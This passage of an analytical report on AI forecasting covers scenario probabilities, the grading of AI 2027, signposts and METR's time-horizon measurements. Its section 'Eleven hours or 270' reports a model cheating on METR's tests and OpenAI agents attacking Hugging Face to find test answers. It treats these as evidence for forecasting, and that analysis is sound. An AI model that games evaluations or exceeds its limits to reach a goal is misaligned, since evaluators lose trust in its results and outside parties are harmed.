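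The British office says its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because the real future could mix several of them or pass from one to another. Britain might look like Augmented Growth in 2028 and Transformation Economy in 2030. Giving each scenario a 20% probability would be meaningless, because dividing 100% among them makes sense only if exactly one must happen. The five also leave out most of the 15,625 possible combinations of scores.

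One worry is that probabilities will distort readers' judgement, because people lean on any number they are given. A survey by the website AI Digest provides some evidence for this. It asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025 and gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was already months out of date. The median forecast for the end of the year was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* estimates that with the right starting figure, $6.4 billion, and the growth rates many respondents assumed, the forecast might have reached $19.2 billion, so the old figure explains only a small part of the error. The evidence is also indirect, because respondents were given a revenue figure, not a probability.

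### Readers supply weights anyway

If a report gives no likelihoods, many readers will assume that the middle scenario is the most likely, or that all the scenarios are equally likely. In the British set, AI progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one, so a reader who weights them equally gives take-off a 20% probability, though nobody argued for that figure.

The office also expresses some likelihoods in words, saying that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030 and that it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. The second statement fits poorly with Open Frontier, which has the highest score for wide access. The office evidently thinks some futures are more probable than others, and numerical probabilities would have made that opinion easier to challenge.

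Budget choices also imply probabilities. For example, a ministry could spend its last £1 million on retraining, which helps only if AI progress is slow, or on an emergency team, which helps only in a take-off but would then do ten times as much good as retraining does under slow progress. The two options have equal expected value if the chance of take-off is 1 in 11, or about 9%, so a ministry that chooses retraining is acting as if the chance were lower.

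This reply is weaker than forecasters sometimes suggest, because we can infer a probability from a budget only if we know the stakes. If the team would do fifty times as much good, the break-even chance falls to about 2%, so the same choice implies a different belief. A ministry could also be following a rule that uses no probabilities, such as avoiding the worst outcome. Still, the example shows that refusing to estimate likelihood doesn't keep it out of the decision.

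### Numbers for questions, stories for the rest

Attaching probabilities to dated questions instead of whole stories avoids the overlap problem. The British office's three capability levels for 2030 suit this approach: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Once the boundaries between the levels are defined, exactly one will apply on 31 December 2030.

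For illustration, an adviser might put these at 30%, 50% and 20%, and estimate a 40% chance that British unemployment reaches recession levels if the middle outcome occurs. The chance of both is then 50% × 40%, or 20%. Transformation Economy is one detailed story about how both might happen, and nobody needs to estimate the likelihood of the story itself.

Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios. They also rate signals for robustness, meaning how consistent and independent they are. Trends in computing power and capital investment rate high, as does the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. The continuation of scaling laws rates medium, and specific dates and forecasts of economic impact rate low. A planner could therefore reasonably put numbers on both next year's computing power and unemployment in 2030, with much wider ranges for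 unemployment.

### The record of short-range forecasts

Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve within a year. The AI Digest survey is a useful test because its respondents followed AI closely. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in the field, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Value given at first | Median forecast | Outcome |
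|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
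| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents' forecasts were good on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They were much worse on revenue and public concern, which are closer to what a treasury or a regulator needs to know. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so we can't use scores on one-year questions to decide whose long-range date to believe.

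Survey respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during the year. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A common measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The gaps here are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.70, which give a score of 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge anybody's forecasting, but a series of scenarios without probabilities could not provide even this much evidence.

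A count of hits is harder to interpret because it leaves out how confident the forecasters were. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. It would be a poor record if the forecasters had been 90% sure each time, and a very good one if the forecasts were long shots.

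*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) avoids this difficulty. A forecaster chose ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year, and gave five about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. If those probabilities are sound, AI should be able to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by then. Two AI models helped a great deal with the scoring in August, which is convenient but gives AI systems a part in judging forecasts about AI.

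Panels of recognised experts have not clearly done better. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel, says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Epoch AI mentions a study in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records) drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological work. Sarma and colleagues say there is no evidence on whose judgement should count for more, because AI researchers rarely have forecasting records and superforecasters rarely know the field.

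### Ten steps at 80%

A storyline describes one future as a detailed sequence of steps. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The whole story is unlikely even though each step is likely. Readers tend to miss this because added detail makes a story more vivid, even though each added condition makes it less likely.

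*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known AI storyline. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows.

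People can bet on parts of the AI 2027 scenario separately. On the prediction market Manifold, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave a 70% chance to the forecast of OpenBrain's revenue, 62% to a shift in the mainstream view of AI, 48% to AI that can do everything taught in a computer science degree, 28% to a public model trained with a certain amount of computing power, and 9% to China's Communist Party nationalising AI research. If the five were independent, the chance of all of them would be about 0.5%. They are probably linked, since faster progress would make several more likely, but the chance of all five can't exceed the 9% chance of the least likely one. The market was small, so the individual odds are rough.

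Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, repeated in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* his earlier view that events had only a very small probability of going exactly as described. That is true of every detailed story, including an uneventful one, so a fairer test is how often events come close. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance that at least eight happen is 68%. A plan built on the scenario could still be useful in most of those cases, unless it depends on one of the missing steps.

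The better defence of detail is that it exposes assumptions. The AI Futures Project makes this argument in *AI 2040*, its second storyline, published in July 2026, which recommends a path instead of forecasting one. In the storyline, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Under the group's method, which it calls scenario scrutiny, anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a detailed and plausible story in which it works. The group thinks most AI policy proposals fail this test.

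A writer describing the second year of "an international agreement with inspections" must settle questions that a speech can skip, including who looks for secret data centres, what happens when a country refuses entry to an inspector, and how the deal survives a change of president. *AI 2040* comes with separate papers on covert projects, verification and how the agreement might decay.

A weakness of the method is that the people who favour a plan also choose the obstacles it meets. *AI 2040* starts from a successful negotiation, so it tests how the agreement would work much more than whether the two governments would sign it. The group says it does not expect the plan to happen, but that the effects it describes are predictions of what would follow if governments adopted it. Readers therefore need another source for how likely adoption is.

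### AI 2027, graded

Kokotajlo and his co-authors said that their goal in *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, and they included many figures in the story that others could check.

Even so, many readers misunderstood the date. In a note added in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 had been its most likely single year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. As an invented example, if the chance is 5% for 2026, 18% for 2027, 15% for 2028, 11% for 2029 and 8% for 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2030 and there is a 77% chance that human-level AI arrives after 2027. A storyline can use only one date, and readers naturally take it as the central estimate.

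There was some reason to trust the group. In 2021 Kokotajlo had written a storyline called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who didn't check the storyline's date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the following years. But the blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and people are more likely to remember storylines that came close than those that didn't.

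In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the first months of the *AI 2027* scenario with actual events. For each measurable prediction, the group estimated a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against 85% in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while that of OpenBrain, its counterpart in the scenario, did so in June. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against $18 billion in the scenario. The group judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, though it admitted some had been easy. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but estimated that the actual lead was at most two months.

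The figure of 0.65 depends on the group's choice to average by category, which gave between 0.58 and 0.66. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, because seven of them concern computing power, where progress was close to the story. For a milestone 20 months away in the story, a pace of 0.65 means 31 months and 0.84 means 24. The group's choice was sensible because computing power is easier to predict than what AI can do with it, but a critic or an admirer could pick the other figure.

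One of the gradings is too lenient. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The grading should use the published curve because that is the forecast readers saw in April 2025.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, was milder, finding that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". But those predictions had looked only about five months ahead, so a one-month delay means that progress ran at about 0.83 times the predicted pace. At that pace, a five-year prediction would come true a year late.

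In August 2026 the group graded the story again, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and put the pace at 70% to 90%, with Kokotajlo settling on about 75%. Part of the improvement is real, and part comes from dropping the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including some on which events had lagged. The worst numerical error was on public concern about AI, which had not increased in the survey the group had chosen. The story also has the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and the group conceded that it had seen no sign of this.

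By November the argument had reversed. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to the AI blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland concluded that, if METR was right, this acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In the same month, the technology writer Naam argued the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, he found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or the benchmark trends implied.

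Both findings could be right. METR looked at the speed of one company's progress, and Naam at the length of the tasks AI completes in other companies' everyday work. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Until it does, we can't tell from either finding whether the storyline is ahead or behind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by 2027. A scorecard with the same title, *Situational Awareness* (2026), graded eight of the essay's main predictions after two years. It found three on track, two open, two too early to judge, and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. The scorecard also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to shift the standard later.

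### Dates that move

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts moved later and then earlier again. In January 2026 the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing The Guardian, reported that the group now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034 (*Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*). In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. By November all the group's forecasters expected a more advanced milestone, an AI that can take over AI research, in 2027. Lifland's median for it had previously been about 2030.

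New data accounts for only part of the April change. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought an automated coder must handle from three years of human work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he was using, that judgement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

The August update shows how much the date depends on such inputs. The group's simplest model is based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubles their speed today, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times faster. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the date in spring 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as company surveys suggested, the date would be late 2027. If programmers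 were only 1.2 times faster today, the top of the range METR had measured, it would be spring 2029, though METR thought its measurement was too low.

Forecasters can reasonably revise often, because they should change their numbers when they learn something. If they could predict the direction of the next change, they should have made it already. Zvi complains that the November change came late, since the companies had been reporting faster progress for months. Kokotajlo had given the acceleration that occurred about a 4% chance. Any forecaster will occasionally see a 4% event happen, but one who sees this often is setting ranges that are too narrow.

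Larger groups have also changed their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that in a survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The survey respondents put the full automation of all jobs at 2116. How a question is worded can also shift answers about a single milestone by 10 to 15 years. On the forecasting website Metaculus, estimates had fallen by 2025 from about 50 years away to about five, which implied a date around 2030. By July 2026, the site's date for the first general AI system had moved later, to October 2032.

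A government that uses these numbers needs more than their average. It can give each date a range at least as wide as the recent revisions and distrust any plan that fails if the date moves by three years.

The British scenarios can't be graded this way because they carry no probabilities. When the office revised its 2023 set in 2026, it found that its critical uncertainties still captured the main questions, a modest success. But it also rewrote all the evidence behind them and redrew the ends of its scales, because AI capabilities, investment and adoption had grown dramatically. If the 2023 team had put a probability on each level of capability, the revision would have shown whether the growth surprised them. As it is, nobody can say whether the team was wrong or whether the next set deserves more trust.

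### If this policy, then what chance?

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if something else happens first. Sarma and colleagues want more of them because they would show ministers how the odds differ between policies.

For example, a panel might estimate the chance of a serious AI escape by the end of 2028 if parliament passes a law allowing officials to cut off rented servers, and the chance if it doesn't. If the estimates are 6% with the law and 10% without it, the law appears to reduce the risk by four percentage points, and ministers can compare that reduction with the law's cost.

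But the comparison can mislead, because governments pass laws when they are worried. In the following illustration, AI systems are equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly tame, and the law cuts the risk by 40% in both cases.

| | Chance that parliament passes the law | Chance of escape without it | Chance of escape with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems | 80% | 20% | 12% |
| Tame systems | 20% | 5% | 3% |

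A well-informed panel would infer that if the law passes, the systems are probably dangerous. It would therefore forecast a 10.2% chance of escape with the law and 8% without it, which makes the law look harmful even though it helps whether or not the systems are dangerous. To avoid this, the question can ask forecasters to suppose that parliament decided by lottery, so that the law's passing carries no information about the danger. Forecasters find such questions odd, and nobody can score the forecast for the case that doesn't happen.

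Some published forecasts of AI milestones are conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. To get an unconditional forecast, a planner also has to estimate the chance of a slowdown and the chance of the milestone if one happens. If the chance of some milestone by 2028 is 60% at full speed and 10% with a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 45%. The AI Futures Project would also have to say how long a pause must last before its forecast no longer applies, since OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026.

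### Forecasts that change what they predict

People act on forecasts, which can make the forecasts more or less likely to come true. Social scientists call this reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues' main example is the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The industry later built its technology roadmaps around the trend, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the trend.

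AI forecasts may work in the same way, if investors who expect human-level AI soon pay for the data centres that bring it closer. Marcus makes this accusation about *AI 2027*, calling such material practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic because it helps them raise money. The storyline reached powerful people. Vice President JD Vance mentioned it, and White House adviser Sriram Krishnan complained publicly after Kokotajlo's dates moved later. Marcus also says that America built its national AI policy around the idea. That is hard to establish, because the companies' leaders were already predicting human-level AI within five years when *AI 2027* appeared, and competition with China gave Washington separate reasons for its policy.

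A warning can make its own forecast wrong, because ministers who hear that a disaster is likely may prevent it. In an invented example, the chance of a disaster is 50% if nobody warns of it, and each percentage point in the published forecast leads the government to take precautions that lower the chance by 0.4 points. Publishing 50% reduces the real chance to 30%, while publishing 30% reduces it to 38%. Only a forecast of about 36% matches the real chance, since 50 − 0.4 × 36 is about 36. A forecaster who knew how the government would react could honestly publish that number, but forecasters seldom know.

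A forecaster can instead publish what will happen if nobody reacts, as the AI Futures Project now does. This keeps the warning at full strength, but if governments do react, nobody can check its accuracy. The group's *AI 2040* goes further and describes a path the group wants governments to follow. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecast can be valuable as a shared target, as Moore's was for chipmakers. But chipmakers had a commercial reason to keep up with his forecast, whereas a company that slowed down to follow *AI 2040* before its rivals did would fall behind them.

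## Signposts: telling which scenario is unfolding

Ministers who disagree about how probable their scenarios are can still learn from events if they decide beforehand which events would be evidence for which scenario. A signpost is an observable fact chosen in advance as such evidence. For example, the two endings of CFG's Plateau scenario differ in the size of the gains from one huge training run, so the size of those gains is a signpost.

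A trend is the direction in which a measured quantity is moving, such as the growing length of the tasks AI can complete. It is useful as a signpost only if it differs between scenarios. A headline reports something an editor found striking after it happened. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected several in November, including a warning from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, of a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. The most influential new evidence behind the alarm was a single study, so a planner who counted each warning separately would count that study several times. A decision trigger adds a named party and an action to a signpost.

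A signpost also has to be precise enough to check, so it should name the measure, the publisher, the value and the date. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how hard that would be to judge. In October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves finished models to users. From these figures, one reader could conclude that AI had automated nearly half of the research, while another could conclude that it had automated far less.

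### Diagnostic value

A sign's diagnostic value is how much seeing it should change a planner's belief about which scenario is unfolding. As with the causal claims about the Hugging Face attack, this depends on how likely the sign was anyway. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign multiplies the odds of one scenario over another by the ratio of the sign's probabilities in the two scenarios.

Suppose a planner considers only two scenarios, Take-Off and Slow Burn, and thinks they are equally likely. If a sign has a 90% chance of appearing in Take-Off and a 60% chance in Slow Burn, it is 1.5 times as likely in Take-Off, and seeing it raises the planner's probability of Take-Off only to 60%. If the chance in Slow Burn were 10% instead, the sign would be nine times as likely in Take-Off, and seeing it would raise that probability to 90%.

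| Chance of the sign in Take-Off | Chance in Slow Burn | Belief in Take-Off if the sign appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |

The first sign is more useful when it fails to appear, because its absence cuts belief in Take-Off from 50% to 20%. Planners who log only the signs they see would miss this. The third sign is almost conclusive when it appears, but the planner would see it only about once in 18 times, and its absence barely changes the planner's beliefs. Dramatic events, such as an AI system taking over a power grid, are often like this.

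The chances in the first two columns are estimates, and colleagues may disagree about them. Writing them down early still helps, because after the event almost any news can be made to fit a favourite scenario. The estimates can also show that the set of scenarios is incomplete. If a sign had a 2% chance in every scenario and then appeared, the relative probabilities of the scenarios would not change, but the surprise would be a good reason to look for a missing scenario.

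### Signposts in four domains

The table uses the British government's five scenarios and, for geopolitics, CFG's. The last column is a judgement about which scenarios each signpost can help tell apart.

| Domain | Signpost | Who publishes it, and how often | How late it arrives | Scenarios it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and failures | Length of software task that AI completes | METR, periodically, skipping some models | Weeks or months after a model's release | Slow Burn from Take-Off |
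| Capability and failures | Speed of AI research inside companies | The companies, irregularly; METR at Anthropic in November 2026 | Weeks | Take-Off from the rest |
| Capability and failures | Agents exceeding their limits, dated by when it happened | The companies or their victims, case by case | Days to months | Augmented Growth from Open Frontier and Take-Off |
| Markets | Capital spending on data centres | Listed companies, quarterly | About a month after the quarter | Slow Burn from the rest, but only late in the decade |
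| Markets | AI companies' revenue | Press reports; listed companies, quarterly | Days to months | Transformation Economy from Open Frontier |
| Markets | Share of US firms using AI | US Census Bureau, every two weeks | Weeks | Slow Burn from Transformation Economy |
| Institutions | EU enforcement of its AI law | EU and national authorities, at each legal step | Often years after the conduct | Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy, weakly |
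| Geopolitics | Advanced chip sales to China | Chipmakers' accounts, quarterly | About a month after the quarter | Diplomacy from Arms Race |
| Geopolitics | Meetings of the US–China AI dialogue | Both governments, irregularly | Days | Diplomacy from Arms Race |

Capital spending is the easiest of these signposts to follow but currently among the least informative. Tom's Hardware (2026) counted about $725 billion in planned 2026 spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, up 77% on the year before, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, so heavy spending in 2026 fits all five British scenarios. A sharp cut in 2027 would be more informative, since CFG's Plateau would lead a planner to expect one after a disappointing training run.

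Revenue figures for AI companies have come mostly from unnamed sources. Axios reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A mid-August report had put its annualised revenue above $40 billion. OpenAI may have grown that fast in seven weeks, or the two reports may have counted different things. Reuters relied on one source for its figure of more than $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so it will have to publish regular accounts.

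According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026), the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of firms would use AI in about 2031. Adoption often speeds up in its middle years, so this could happen sooner. The measure also gives little indication of how deeply a firm uses AI, and the Transformation Economy scenario depends on firms replacing staff, not just using the software.

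In Europe, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The absence of fines under those duties in early 2027 would therefore be consistent with every scenario. A second postponement would be more informative. The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, which offers an earlier test of whether authorities enforce the rules at all.

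Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August 2026 forecast for the following quarter (HotHardware, 2026). If sales resumed, the US and Chinese governments could be moving towards Diplomacy, or Washington could be allowing sales to please chipmakers while the race went on. If, for illustration, sales had a 50% chance of resuming in Diplomacy and a 20% chance in Arms Race, seeing them resume would raise a planner's belief in Diplomacy from 50% to 71%. Nvidia's accounts also miss smuggled chips and those China makes itself.

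The earliest signposts are often the least useful for telling scenarios apart. The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score, so no test of AI models can distinguish them. Unemployment data could distinguish them, but only after firms had made their choices. These data would also miss very capable AI that developers kept inside their laboratories, so planners worried about that scenario need measurements from inside the companies.

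### RAND's five indicators, nine months on

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues at RAND proposed five domains to monitor. Each relates to a question that forecasters disagree about, so new evidence in a domain should show which view is becoming more plausible. They meant the indicators to structure regular assessment and warned against treating them as tripwires.

| Domain | Status in early 2026 | Question it bears on | Position by November 2026 |
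|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) | Expert level on some tests, well below it on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Are today's methods enough for human-level AI? | Out of date |
| Automation of AI research | Large reported gains in productivity, but people direct the research | Could AI speed up its own development? | Gains larger; people still direct |
| Economic utility | Some workers more productive, nothing visible in national statistics | How far does use lag behind capability? | Firms' use rising slowly |
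| Compute investment | Training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Does more computing power keep bringing gains? | Spending up; cost per run unclear |
| Sensitive capabilities, such as hacking and biology | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Has knowledge become operational ability? | Out of date for hacking |

The first entry was already doubtful when it appeared, because the best reported score on ARC-AGI-2 was hard to describe as far below expert level. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles meant to resist memorisation. An earlier chapter of the same report gives scores, dated 20 February 2026, of roughly 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and roughly 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

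FrontierMath followed within months. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's June correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the correction could not plausibly explain a rise that large.

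Hacking capability advanced just as fast. The July attack on Hugging Face was a complex operation, but it is not evidence of progress in biology, which Sarma and colleagues put in the same row. A single row can't show that hacking capability has advanced while biological capability may not have.

The entry on AI research has held up better. METR found that most progress at Anthropic still came from researchers using AI as an assistant, not from AI working alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The economic entry has probably held up too, since a rise of a few points in firms' use of AI would be hard to see in national productivity figures. The investment entry is harder to check because the $725 billion also pays for running AI products, so we can't tell from it what a single training run costs.

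Sarma and colleagues' choice of domains and questions has therefore held up much better than their account of where things stood. They argue that annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly, and their own table supports this.

### The time horizon and its ceiling

METR's time horizon may be the best-known signpost in AI. METR takes a set of software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and has an AI agent attempt them. It then fits a curve, which can be written as

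chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is 50%. The 80% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds four times in five, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), as METR (2026) explains. With a *β* of 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The method needs tasks that are too hard for the model, and METR has been running out of them. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so one extra success among them raises the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours and regards measurements above that as unreliable. A planner who had chosen a 40-hour horizon as a signpost could not have relied on these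 measurements to tell when a model reached it.

The estimates for existing models also change when METR changes its method. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied annual growth from tenfold to seventeenfold. In March, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

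Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A small improvement in the lower range would look like a large jump, which a planner could mistake for the start of Take-Off.

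METR published a new version on 20 November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check but did worse on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. This weakness matters for Take-Off, which depends on AI being able to choose research directions as well as write code.

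Even good measurements come out late. METR says on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity, may take some time to measure a new model and may skip some models altogether. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a two-month-old figure is about 30% below the current value.

### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on its standard setup. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). Under that rule, Sol's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours, below Mythos Preview's. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that excluding them gave 71 hours, but with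 a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed the data for several of the longest tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Two of them would have passed a 40-hour signpost, but the third would not.

METR had fixed its scoring rule in advance, which settled which number to use but did not make that number right. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly, while counting it as success overstates Sol's skill at the work itself. The safest reading is that the horizon was at least around 11 hours, and that METR could not say how much longer.

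The cheating was also a signpost for security, which the British scenarios score separately from capability. A model that breaks the rules of a test this often is evidence of a low security score. Two weeks after METR's post, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. For planners, the evidence about security was more useful than the finding that cheating made capability harder to measure.

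### Why the success rate matters

Naam bases his criticism of the benchmark trends on the 80% horizon in real work, which he estimates at about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times higher. Part of the gap comes from METR's definition, which uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take. A specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which could come from the messiness of real work.

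OpenAI's own figures may explain why he sees progress differently from the people alarmed by its speed. From March to October, the company's agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's curve can be roughly fitted to each month's pair of rates, assuming the typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one.

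| | *β* | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.0 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 0.66 | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, only a little slower than METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% estimates are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in the data, so the exact minutes should not be trusted. But the pattern fits the slow growth that Naam found at OpenAI.

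The right success rate depends on the scenario. A researcher can start ten agents and discard the five that fail, so the 50% horizon is reasonable to watch for Take-Off. A company replacing its accounts department can't discard half the work, so even 80% is too low for Transformation Economy.

### Saturation, targets and interested parties

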